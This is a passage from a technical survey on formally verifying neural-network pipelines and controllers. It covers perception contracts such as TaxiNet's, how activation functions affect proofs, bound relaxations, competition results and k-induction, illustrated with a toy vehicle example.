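- If q ≤ 9 + e, the new sum is at most (9 + e + q)/2, which is at most 9 + e and therefore at most 10.
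- If q > 9 + e, the estimate is 0 and the new sum is q, which is at most 10.

The invariant p + v ≤ 10 therefore holds for any sequence of estimator errors up to 1. With e = 1.5, the contract allows an estimator that always overestimates by 1.5, and the vehicle then approaches a stopping point at 10.5. From p = 4 and v = 0, its positions are 4, 4, 7.25, 8.875, 9.69 and 10.09, so it passes the wall on its fifth move. A particular estimator that satisfies this contract might still be safe, but the contract alone is not enough to prove it.

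Now suppose the contract bounds only the range of d. The tightest such bound for the exact estimator is 0 ≤ d ≤ 9, because a vehicle starting at 0 gets the estimate 9 and one near the stopping point gets an estimate near 0. An estimator that always returns 9 also satisfies this contract. With that estimator, Stage 2 sets the speed to 4.5 in every step, and a vehicle starting at 0 moves to 4.5, 9 and 13.5. Because the contract allows this unsafe system, no invariant can complete the proof. A contract, like a bridge predicate, has to preserve the relation between input and output.

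Dividing the input range into cells recovers some of this relation. On a cell l ≤ q ≤ u, the contract gives d ≤ ReLU(9 − l + e), and the check passes if u + ReLU(9 − l + e)/2 ≤ 10. With e = 0, the check took five cells. With e = 0.9, the top cell must begin above 9.9, and bisection ends with eight cells. With e = 1, the property still holds, but bisection never ends because the top cell always fails, as it did for the candidate p + v ≤ 9. An SMT solver that receives the contract as a formula in q and d does not need the range to be divided.

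Under the loosest contract that keeps the vehicle safe, the estimator may report up to twice the distance to the wall. A state with p + v > 10 passes the wall on its next move, so the estimator must ensure q + d/2 ≤ 10, which means d ≤ 2(10 − q). IC3 would find this lemma by searching backwards through the stages.

The stages differ in the kinds of error they tolerate. If stage 2 multiplied d by any factor up to 1, instead of by 1/2, the vehicle would still be safe for e ≤ 1, because q + (9 + e − q) = 9 + e, which is at most 10. But if stage 2 could add a constant error, however small, the vehicle might move forward a little in every step and eventually pass the wall. A test report that gives only each stage's average error would not show this difference.

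### Stages that read images

The contract is a formula because the estimator's input is a number with a known meaning. If the first stage receives a photograph instead, we would like to require an estimate near 5 for every photograph taken 5 metres from the wall, but there is no formula for that set of photographs.

In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed building contracts from the training data. A clustering algorithm groups nearby training inputs with the same label, and each group defines a region with a centre and a radius. A network verifier (they used Reluplex) then tries to prove that every input in the region receives that label. They tested this on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Starting from about 2.7 million labelled inputs, they obtained proofs for 177 regions. For 125 of these, they proved that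 the network always gives the right advice. For the other 52, they ruled out only particular wrong answers.

ACAS Xu takes five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so its regions have a physical meaning. For images, the region around a training photograph contains versions of it with slightly changed pixels, and a camera may never take another picture that close to it. Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate the approach with a car that must stop within three seconds of a red light, but their proof applies only when the image falls in a verified region. They therefore want a run-time guard to detect all other images and trigger a safe response.

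#### Working backwards from the rest of the system

Another approach leaves the network out of the analysis and derives the conditions its outputs must meet for the whole system to satisfy its requirements. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system for taxiing aircraft. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

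They describe the controller and the aircraft as a finite transition system, with position and heading each divided into intervals, and let the estimates take any value. The algorithm marks the violations as errors and works backwards. If the aircraft's own movement leads from a state to an error, the algorithm marks that state as an error too, because no estimate can prevent the movement. The assumption then forbids exactly the estimates that lead to an error. This is the weakest possible assumption, meaning that a camera and network satisfy it if and only if the whole system is safe.

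Position and heading are each divided into three intervals, which gives nine possible estimates. One part of the assumption concerns an aircraft that is well to the right of the line and points further right. The only safe command in that state is to turn left, so the only acceptable estimates are the three that make the controller turn left. The network may misjudge the position or the heading as long as the controller still turns left. Like the vehicle's bound d ≤ 2(10 − q), this condition relates the true state to the estimate and allows harmless errors.

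Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute an assumption about the estimates alone, since a deployed aircraft may have no other way to know its true position. This assumption works where the range contract for d failed, because it covers whole sequences of estimates. The modelled aircraft starts in one known state and each command has one outcome, so the estimates so far determine the commands and therefore its position. If the model included wind or slipping tyres, the same estimates could lead to several positions, and the assumption would have to forbid more estimates.

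With three position intervals, the model had 99 states, the estimate-only assumption had 7, and the computation took less than 0.1 seconds. With 101 intervals, the model had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

This proves one half of the assume-guarantee rule. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove the other half, that the camera and TaxiNet satisfy the assumption. They propose using the assumption for training and testing, and as a run-time monitor. With the model checker PRISM, they confirmed that the modelled system is safe with the monitor in place. But for both versions of TaxiNet they tried, the probability that the network violates the assumption at some point approached 1 over long runs. An aircraft with this monitor would therefore need a safe way to respond to a violation.

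#### A generator in place of the camera

A third approach replaces the camera with a network, as the image benchmarks of the verification competition do. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator g(s, z) that produces an image for the state s. The input z represents everything else that affects the image, such as lighting. The contract for the camera is that every real image taken in state s lies within distance ε of g(s, z) for some z.

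Under this contract, a verifier can let z take all its values, allow every image within ε of the generated one, and bound the controller's actions. The result covers every state the real system can reach. Ma and colleagues prove this by induction over the time steps and use it for a fixed number of steps. The same substitution would also work in a one-step check of an inductive invariant.

They also avoid verifying every initial state. They draw N initial states at random and count how many pass, and if V of them do, a new initial state is safe with probability at least

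V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. If 1,000 sampled states all passed, we could be 95% confident that at least 95.7% of initial states are safe for the chosen number of steps. The guarantee is probabilistic only over starting states, because it covers every image that the contract allows. Calculations with the generator cannot show whether the real camera satisfies the contract.

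#### Contracts with probabilities

In Păsăreanu and colleagues' closed-loop study of TaxiNet, the perception contract consists of measured frequencies. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted how often each true value led to each estimate. For the heading, the frequencies were:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
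| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The model replaces the camera and the network with a random draw from the matching row. The size of this contract depends on the number of possible estimates, not the size of the network. PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. This computation took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

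A run-time guard improved the results by rejecting images in which the activity of certain neurons matches a pattern associated with large errors. After a rejection, the system takes another picture. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and the heading estimate was right for 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images. In the published model, the system gives up after ten rejections in a row. The probability of that is 0.179 to the tenth power, or about 3 in 100 million. This figure assumes that each picture is an independent draw, but in fog one rejection would probably be followed by another.

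*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark groups and measuring the frequencies separately for each. Using a single table for all images amounts to assuming that the lighting changes at random at every step.

Frequencies are a poor basis for an inductive invariant, which has to cover every possible transition, however rare. The zero in the table means that none of 2,101 images with a left heading led to the estimate "right". If the images are independent samples, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues list eight images in their appendix in which the network confused the two sides of the centre line, although they remark that it does not do this. When they computed confidence intervals for the safety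 probabilities, they ignored all transitions that never occurred in the data, and the calculation did not get beyond four steps within two hours.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, treat contracts of this kind as documentation of how a component should behave and under which conditions, not as guarantees. They also want perception components to report "unknown" when those conditions fail, so that later stages can respond. A contract for such a component needs a case for "unknown", and the controller must be safe when it receives that output.

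### One controller for each manoeuvre

Contracts can also divide a task over time. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) train a simulated model racing car to drive on any track made of five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Each kind of segment is a mode with a precondition (a region where the car enters) and a postcondition (a region where it leaves).

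The car is safe on every such track if two kinds of check pass. First, from every state in a mode's entry region, the car must reach the exit region without hitting a wall. Second, every exit region must lead into the entry region of whichever segment comes next. The mode serves as the stage counter and changes only after many steps of driving. The checks also prove that the car keeps making progress, which an inductive invariant alone would not.

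The car senses its surroundings only through 21 laser distance measurements, so another network has to identify the current segment. Ivanov and colleagues verify each mode with this network and all the controllers included, so the proof also covers steps in which the network misidentifies the segment and the wrong controller is active.

An algorithm finds the regions from simulations, which provide examples of starting states that lead to a crash and of states that lead to other states. It computes the smallest boxes consistent with all these examples, and the verifier then checks the result. The entry region was only 8 centimetres wide, in a corridor 1.5 metres wide.

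Even with this division, the proofs for all four turns took about 36,500 hours of computation, or 19 days on the 80-core machine if every core is always busy. The verifier split each turn into 1,000 cases, which took between 6 and 12 hours each on average. The networks accounted for only about 5% of the time, and most of the rest went into the car's motion and the many combinations of walls that the laser beams could hit. Imprecision at the interfaces also added many cases. The controller acts only every 0.1 seconds, so the proofs had to allow for the car being up to 25 centimetres into a segment before the switch. Without this allowance, 20 cases per turn were enough, instead of 1,000.

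Ivanov and colleagues also trained single networks to drive a whole track, but none completed a lap. This supports dividing the learning task, though it does not show how hard a successful single controller would have been to verify.

### Contracts or one joined network

The alternative to contracts is to connect the stages and verify the result as one large network. *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) presents a platform that accepts such problems. The user states one property over a pipeline of several networks, or of a network followed by a support vector machine (another kind of trained classifier), and specifies which outputs become which inputs. CAISAR then translates the problem for different verifiers and SMT solvers. In 2022, automatically deriving a separate goal for each stage was still future work, so the user had to supply the contracts.

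Verifiers can also check relational contracts. A counterexample to d ≤ ReLU(9 − q + e) is an input with d > 0 and d > 9 − q + e, and VNN-LIB 2.0 can express these conditions.

Joining the networks avoids the search for a contract and loses no information at the interface. Suppose the vehicle's estimator has an error of up to 1.5 when q is below 5 and none nearer the wall. The contract with e = 1.5 is true of this estimator but too loose to prove safety, whereas a check of the joined network can succeed. When a contract is too loose, the failed proof gives a counterexample consisting of values for q and d. If running the estimator on q doesn't produce that d, the contract needs to be tighter around q, for example with separate error limits for positions above and below 5.

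Joining stages into one network makes the verification problem larger. Two stages with 50 ReLU neurons each have up to 2⁵⁰ activation patterns separately, but up to 2¹⁰⁰ when joined. Bound propagation avoids listing the patterns, but its errors in the first stage grow as they pass through the second. Retraining any stage also invalidates a joined proof. With contracts, a new estimator only has to be checked against its own contract, and the rest of the proof remains valid.

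The choice between using contracts and joining the networks depends on the interface, though none of the studies above verifies the same pipeline both ways. Contracts suit interfaces with a few meaningful quantities, such as a distance or a heading, because people can write down and test the required relation. They are also the only option if one stage is a camera or another component without a usable model. If the first stage passes on hundreds of numbers with no individual meaning, as a language model does when it turns a sentence into a vector, a good contract is hard even to write, and joining the networks is better if the verifier can handle the combined network.

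## What activation functions do to the proof

Whether engineers use contracts or join the stages, they must eventually prove claims about neural networks. How hard this is depends heavily on the activation function. ReLU keeps a claim within linear arithmetic but can split it into a huge number of cases. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid don't create these cases, but no known algorithm can settle every claim about networks that use them exactly.

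### ReLU and its cases

Suppose a ReLU neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the neuron is undecided, and an exact proof must cover both possibilities, so each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. Each case is easy to check with linear programming, because the network reduces to a linear formula.

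An SMT solver can treat d = ReLU(z) as "z > 0 and d = z, or z ≤ 0 and d = 0", which doesn't multiply unknowns together. If the environment is linear too, the whole induction query stays within linear arithmetic. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, recall that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but every known exact algorithm for verification takes exponential time in the worst case.

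Isac and colleagues also show how to move logical conditions into the network, which could help with IC3's queries. If y₁ ≥ 0 expresses one condition and y₂ ≥ 0 another, then −ReLU(−y₁) − ReLU(−y₂) is at least 0 exactly when both hold. The expression y₁ + ReLU(y₂ − y₁) equals the larger of y₁ and y₂, so it is at least 0 exactly when either condition holds. Twenty lemmas with two parts each would add about 40 neurons to a query, instead of expanding into over a million lists of alternatives. But some of the new neurons may be undecided, and the verifier would still have to handle their cases.

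### The triangle relaxation

Verifiers avoid most of the cases by replacing an undecided neuron with linear bounds. The graph of ReLU never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. The line from (l, 0) to (u, u) has slope u/(u − l), so for every z between l and u:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The output is also at least 0 and at least z. These three bounds enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which gives the triangle relaxation its name. The neuron's actual graph forms two of the triangle's sides.

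For the vehicle, the candidate p + v ≤ 10 means that q lies between 0 and 10. The neuron's input is 9 − q, so l = −1 and u = 9, and the upper bound becomes:

ReLU(9 − q) ≤ 9(10 − q)/10 = 9 − 0.9q

The new speed is half of this, at most 4.5 − 0.45q. The new sum of position and speed therefore satisfies

q + v' ≤ 4.5 + 0.55q

which is at most 10. This proves the induction step without any splitting, whereas interval bisection needed five cells. Interval bounds allow the largest q to occur with the largest speed, but the sloping line preserves the fact that a larger q means a lower speed. The candidate p + v ≤ 9, on which bisection never finished, is even easier. There the neuron's input is never negative, so the relaxation is exact and the new sum is 4.5 + 0.5q, which is at most 9.

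In both proofs, the bound equals the limit at the largest q. A linear solver can verify this case, but α,β-CROWN cannot, because it proves only strict inequalities.

The relaxation loses accuracy between the two ends. At q = 9 it allows a speed of 0.45, although the real speed is 0. This error is harmless here because the sum is only 9.45, but in larger networks the errors of many neurons add up.

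### Branch and bound

Two neurons can pass on a number unchanged by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the output is at most x + 0.1. The triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≥ 0, so at x = 0 it allows an output of 0.5, and the proof fails even though the claim is true.

Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem. For x ≥ 0, one neuron outputs x and the other outputs 0, so the relaxation is exact. For x ≤ 0, the roles are swapped and the relaxation is again exact. Branch and bound, which α,β-CROWN uses, repeats such splits wherever the bounds are still too loose. It can split the range of an input, or split an undecided neuron into its active and inactive cases. One split can decide several neurons, as it decides both in this example, so practical proofs often need far fewer than 2ⁿ cases.

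To bound a whole network, α,β-CROWN combines the neurons' linear bounds into one linear formula in the inputs. Li and colleagues explain that the formula's minimum over a box is easy to find by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lower end and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper end. The verifier can also improve the bounds before it splits anything. An undecided ReLU has many valid lower lines, with slopes between 0 and 1, and α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. β-CROWN then includes the decisions from earlier splits in the bound calculation. Ladner and colleagues report that the tool also uses exact mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, and cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the bounds.

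### Smooth functions and an open problem

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh has a similar shape but runs from −1 to 1. Softplus, ln(1 + e^z), is a smooth approximation of ReLU. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. None of these functions consists of finitely many linear pieces, so a solver cannot check them piece by piece.

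Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparisons is true. In the 1950s he asked whether such an algorithm exists once the exponential function is added, and nobody knows the answer. Isac and colleagues proved that verification of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations is decidable if and only if this extended arithmetic is decidable. NLReLU, a rarely used function, is ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

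One half of the proof is short. A solver for the extended arithmetic could verify the networks because the equation y = sigmoid(x) is equivalent to (e^x + 1)y = e^x, and the other activation functions have similar translations. For the converse, the proof has to build the logarithm out of activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

With the logarithm available, multiplication follows from ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, and the exponential function follows through a further known result.

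A solution to Tarski's problem would settle whether verifying sigmoid networks is decidable, but there may be an easier way. The converse needs NLReLU, and the paper leaves its removal to future work, so the theorem does not show that verifying networks with only sigmoids is as hard as Tarski's problem. It also does not show that verifying sigmoid networks is undecidable. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that verification is decidable for networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoid-type functions.

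The theorem does not mention softplus or GELU. The short half extends to softplus, since y = softplus(x) is equivalent to e^y = 1 + e^x. GELU is less convenient because it contains the normal distribution function, but many implementations replace that function with a tanh-based approximation, which the extended arithmetic can express.

The question becomes decidable again if we allow a small error ε in the output. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that computing a network's largest output up to ε is NP-complete for any Lipschitz-continuous activation function, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softplus and GELU are all Lipschitz-continuous.

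### Safe, or unsafe within a tolerance

dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear real arithmetic, works with such a tolerance, δ. Given an induction query, it returns one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" means that no CTI exists, and this answer is exact. "δ-satisfiable" means that a CTI exists if every inequality in the query is loosened by up to δ. The original query may or may not have a solution, so the system is only unsafe within δ.

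The first answer is enough for IC3 to add a lemma. After the second, IC3 should run the pipeline from the state the solver returns and check whether the next state really lies in the forbidden region. If it does not, IC3 can repeat the query with a smaller δ.

Reducing δ may never help for the vehicle. The invariant p + v ≤ 10 is correct, but a vehicle at rest at position 10 stays there, with a sum of exactly 10. This state satisfies the query for every positive δ once the solver loosens "the new sum exceeds 10" to "the new sum exceeds 10 − δ". dReal can therefore return "unsafe within δ" however small δ is. These solvers work better with invariants for which every step from the boundary leads strictly inside.

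Other algorithms apply the tolerance to the success result instead. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses a branch-and-bound algorithm to test whether a function is non-negative. The algorithm reports success when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum differ by at most δ and the upper bound is not negative. The real minimum could then be as low as −δ, so the function is shown to be non-negative only to within δ. An IC3 implementation could not safely add a lemma on that basis unless the claim included a margin larger than δ.

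### Bounding a curve

Linear bounds also work for smooth functions. Softplus curves upward everywhere, so a line segment joining two points on its graph lies above the graph, and any tangent lies below it. The sigmoid and tanh curve upward below zero and downward above it, so on an interval that crosses zero, a verifier has to choose its lines more carefully. It can use, for example, tangents that pass through an endpoint of the graph on that interval.

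The error of these bounds depends on how sharply the function curves. Wei and colleagues list second-derivative limits of 0.25 for softplus, 0.097 for the sigmoid and 0.77 for tanh. On an interval of width w, the line between the end points is off by at most w²/8 times this limit. For softplus and w = 1 that is about 0.03, and dividing the interval into ten equal parts makes it a hundred times smaller. A ReLU whose input can be positive or negative can have an error of 0.25 on an interval of width 1, but a single split at zero removes it. A smooth function needs no such split, but its error never becomes exactly zero, so a claim that holds with no margin may never be proved.

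Wei and colleagues apply the same principle to entire networks. Their networks limit how fast the output can change, which also lets them calculate a limit H on how sharply it can curve. They evaluate the function at the centre of a box, follow its slope to the worst corner and subtract ½H times the squared distance to that corner, rather than bounding the network layer by layer. With n state variables, the worst-case number of boxes grows in proportion to (1/δ)^(n/2), compared with (1/δ)ⁿ with only a limit on the rate of change. For four variables and δ = 0.001, that is a million boxes instead of a trillion, ignoring other factors.

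The algorithm was tested on Lyapunov functions, which must decrease along every trajectory. If a function V decreases along every trajectory, no trajectory can leave a region where V is below a fixed value, so checking that V decreases serves the same purpose as consecution. The table gives the times for this check when a two-layer network computes V.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Wei and colleagues, CPU | Wei and colleagues, GPU |
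|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | about 989 s; 2 of 4 runs timed out | 4.4 s | 0.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle | 2 | 3.8 s | failed | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | about 107 s; 3 of 4 runs timed out | failed | 1.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | over 4 hours | failed | 89 s | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | over 6 hours | failed | 1.9 hours | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 hours | failed | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

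With a third layer, dReal ran for more than an hour on the pendulum and ran out of memory on the unicycle and the third-order system. α,β-CROWN failed because of numerical or internal errors, not timeouts. It finished the simpler check that V is positive for all six systems, taking at most 14 seconds with two layers. The networks suit the new algorithm because they limit the quantities it needs, so the comparison does not show how it would perform on an ordinary trained controller. Even the fastest method took almost 50,000 times as long with eight state variables as with two.

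### The vehicle with a softplus neuron

Suppose an engineer replaces the vehicle's ReLU with softplus, perhaps because smooth functions are easier to train. Stage 1 now computes d = ln(1 + e^(9 − q)), and stage 2 still halves it. The two functions differ by at most ln 2 (about 0.69), and by much less when the vehicle is far from position 9. The table shows the vehicle's position after a start at p = 4, v = 0, and includes GELU for comparison.

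| Activation | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 7 | Step 8 | Step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4 | 7.75 | 8.69 | 8.92 | 8.96 | 8.98 |
| Softplus | 4 | 7.79 | 9.01 | 9.62 | 9.83 | 10.01 |
| GELU | 4 | 7.74 | 8.57 | 8.80 | 8.86 | 8.90 |

With softplus, the vehicle hits the wall at the ninth step. Softplus is always positive, so the speed never reaches zero and the vehicle eventually passes every position. Therefore, no safe inductive invariant exists for any wall position. A sharper softplus, such as ln(1 + e^(10z))/10, would only delay the collision.

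Such a small error matters because the estimator's earlier contract allowed overestimates of up to 1 but also required an estimate of exactly zero once the vehicle was far enough past 9. Softplus stays within the error limit but violates the second requirement. An engineer who compared only the two networks' largest errors would expect the softplus vehicle to be safe.

A proof for a fixed number of steps could also be misleading. If the wall stood at 15, the softplus vehicle would reach it after roughly 800 steps, so a tool could correctly prove safety for 50 steps. IC3 could not find an invariant, but it would have to trace hundreds of predecessors back to an initial state before it could report the violation.

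With GELU, the vehicle is safe again. The conditions p + v ≤ 9 and v ≥ 0 form an inductive invariant. When z is not negative, GELU(z) lies between 0 and z, since it is z times a probability. The new speed is therefore between 0 and (9 − q)/2, and the new sum is at most (9 + q)/2, which is at most 9. Simple linear bounds can thus be enough to prove a particular system safe, without evaluating the normal distribution function, even while the decidability question is open.

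### Attention layers

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, also multiply pairs of vectors that both depend on the input. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, which requires another multiplication. A network with products but no softmax stays within Tarski's decidable arithmetic, although general algorithms for it are much slower than those for linear formulas. Softmax brings back the exponential function, which that arithmetic doesn't include.

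Linear bounds on a product can be very loose. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the best linear bounds on xy allow anything from −1 to 1 at x = y = 0, where the actual product is 0. Splitting both ranges in half reduces the error to a quarter, but attention involves many products, and each may need its own splits.

Softmax causes a different problem, because its outputs always add up to 1 and a verifier that bounds each output separately loses this relation. Suppose the vehicle's estimator had two distance readings, both exactly 5, and averaged them with attention weights. The average would always be 5. But if each score can be anywhere between −1 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88, and the verifier concludes only that the average lies between 1.2 and 8.8.

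Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN supports transformers and can apply branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. The 2026 competition includes a benchmark of vision transformers. These proofs concern single passes through a network, but a controller built from attention layers would need similar bounds over every state in the invariant.

### Errors that grow from step to step

Over-approximation also grows when the output of one calculation becomes the input of the next. Suppose we follow the ReLU vehicle from all its starting states and record only a range for p and a range for v. After one step, the analysis correctly puts p between 0 and 4 and v between 2.5 and 4.5. At step 2, adding the two ranges puts the position between 2.5 and 8.5, but the real range is 4.5 to 6.5. At step 3, the calculated range is 2.75 to 11.75, but the real one is 6.75 to 7.75, and the analysis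 reports a possible collision. Chaining stages within a single step loses information in the same way.

Better tools record relations between variables as well as their ranges. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a friendly competition in which five such tools analysed 12 systems with neural network controllers over bounded times. No controller had more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers, but some of the systems were still too difficult.

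- **Spacecraft docking.** No tool could verify this benchmark, which lasts 40 seconds. Simulations looked stable, but the set computed by the tool CORA grew explosively. JuliaReach succeeded in four seconds after halving the range of starting velocities. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the nonlinear safety condition.
- **Cart with pole.** The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 decisions in ten seconds. Only CORA verified it, in 241 seconds, after shrinking the starting ranges to 40% of their size.
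- **Quadrotor.** CORA needed 30 seconds for 50 control steps. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could only verify a starting set that was a hundred times smaller in each of six dimensions.

The results do not show that either ReLU or smooth activation functions are easier to verify in general. For the TORA cart, the competition used one controller with ReLU activations and two with smooth ones. The times are in seconds.

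| Tool | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 9.7 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.8 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| JuliaReach | 232 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| NNV | 25 | 118 | 64 |

JuliaReach divided the starting set into 240 boxes for the ReLU controller and did not need to divide it for the others. NNV used 384 boxes for the sigmoid controller and 768 for the tanh one, so the choice of tool clearly matters. The ReLU controller had to keep the cart within limits for 20 seconds, while the others had to reach a target within 5. Because the tasks also differed, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the activation function.

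The way a network is trained can matter more than its activation function. Two controllers for an obstacle-avoiding robot had the same architecture, but one had been trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2 seconds and the other in 423 seconds. JuliaReach and NNV verified only the set-trained controller. Engineers who plan to prove a pipeline safe should therefore consider the proof when they train it.

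### Why IC3 feels these limits more

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams and 25 benchmarks. A year later, Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools. The networks in the 2026 competition include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Verifiers therefore now accept networks far larger than any in the closed-loop competition, but they can't necessarily prove every property of such a network.

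A typical question about an image classifier is whether tiny changes to one picture can alter its label. The input region is small, so bounds can often show that most neurons are fixed as active or inactive. IC3's queries cover much larger regions. The vehicle's ReLU is certainly active if q is between 4.9 and 5.1, but the induction check covers every q from 0 to 10, and over that range the ReLU's state is undecided. IC3 can't simply choose smaller regions, because it makes progress only if each lemma excludes many states.

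IC3 also makes many more queries. The competition limits the total time for a benchmark to six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes for each of 100 queries. At that limit, a run with 5,000 queries would take up to 12.5 days. Loose bounds increase the number of queries because they produce weaker lemmas, so IC3 needs more lemmas.

Smooth activations also make predecessors harder to generalise. With ReLU, IC3 can fix which neurons are active at one state and obtain a whole region of true predecessors, and only finitely many such regions exist. Softplus has no activation pattern to fix, but IC3 can use a linear lower bound instead. For example, to find states from which the next speed is at least 1, it can use softplus(z) ≥ z, which gives q ≤ 7. The exact limit is about 7.15, so the region is slightly too small, but it contains only true predecessors. Finitely many regions are no longer guaranteed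 to cover all the predecessors, so the search may continue forever.

One advantage of IC3 over the tools in the closed-loop competition is that errors do not accumulate from one time step to the next, because each query covers a single step and starts from a frame that IC3 can describe exactly. Errors still accumulate through the pipeline stages within each step, but contracts between the stages can limit this if they preserve the relations the proof needs.

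## Finding invariants by k-induction, predicate abstraction and training

No published tool appears to run the full IC3 loop with a network verifier, but researchers have proved neural controllers safe for an unlimited time by other methods. k-induction checks a property over several steps at once. Predicate abstraction sorts the states into finitely many groups and searches them. Training fits a function to example states, and a verifier then checks whether the function proves safety.

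| Method | Where the invariant comes from | Copies of the controller in one query | After a failed proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC3 | Lemmas that exclude bad states | 1 | Block a predecessor one frame earlier |
| k-induction | The safety property, over k steps | k | Increase k |
| Predicate abstraction | The groups that the system may reach | 1 | Split a group |
| Training | A function fitted to examples | 1 | Add the counterexample to the examples |

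### k-induction

Ordinary induction assumes that one state is safe and proves that the next one is too. k-induction assumes that k consecutive states are safe, which gives the proof more to work with. It has two conditions:

1. Base: the first k states of every trace are safe.
2. Step: if k consecutive states are safe, so is every successor of the last one.

Bounded model checking can test the base condition. With k = 1, the step condition is consecution for the safety property itself. The vehicle's property p ≤ 10 fails this condition at the state p = 10, v = 1.

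The property passes with k = 2. Take two consecutive safe states and let q be the position in the second. The pipeline has just set the speed to ReLU(9 − q)/2, so the next position is (9 + q)/2 if q ≤ 9, and q if 9 < q ≤ 10, neither of which exceeds 10. The state p = 10, v = 1 no longer blocks the proof, because the pipeline never sets a speed of 1 at position 10 and so the state has no predecessor. This proof does not require anyone to think of the sum p + v.

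If a property satisfies both conditions for some k, there is still an inductive invariant, which consists of the safe states from which no violation can occur within k − 1 steps. This set satisfies consecution. If x is in the set and x' is a successor of x, putting x in front of any path of k − 1 steps from x' gives a path of k + 1 states. The first k are safe because x is in the set, so the last is safe by the step condition. No path of k − 1 steps from x' therefore contains a violation, so x' is in the set too. For the vehicle with k = 2, the set contains the states with p ≤ 10 and p + v ≤ 10. Since v is never negative, this is the invariant p + v ≤ 10 again.

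When the step condition fails, the solver returns k safe states followed by a violation. Unless the first state is initial, the sequence may be unreachable, so the method tries a larger k. Sometimes no k is large enough. Suppose the vehicle's wheels can slip, so that a step may leave both position and speed unchanged. A vehicle at p = 10, v = 1 can then slip any number of times before it moves to 11, so the step condition fails for every k. The invariant p + v ≤ 10 still holds, because slipping does not change the sum. IC3 can find it by blocking the state p = 10, v = 1 and generalising.

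Requiring all states in a sequence to be different rules this one out, and is sound because a shortest path to a violation never repeats a state. But if each slip also reduces the speed by a tiny amount, the vehicle can pass through any number of different states before it moves, and k-induction fails again.

A stage counter reduces computation for IC3 but not for k-induction. When stage 1, stage 2 and the environment each take their own transition, the vehicle's proof needs k = 6 instead of k = 2, and the query still contains each stage twice.

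### whiRL 2.0 on three network controllers

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) applied k-induction to neural controllers from computer networking. Their earlier tool, whiRL 1.0, used bounded model checking, which could find violations but could prove properties only under strong assumptions, such as very short runs. whiRL 2.0 alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, increasing k by one if neither settles the property. It uses the network verifier Marabou to solve the queries.

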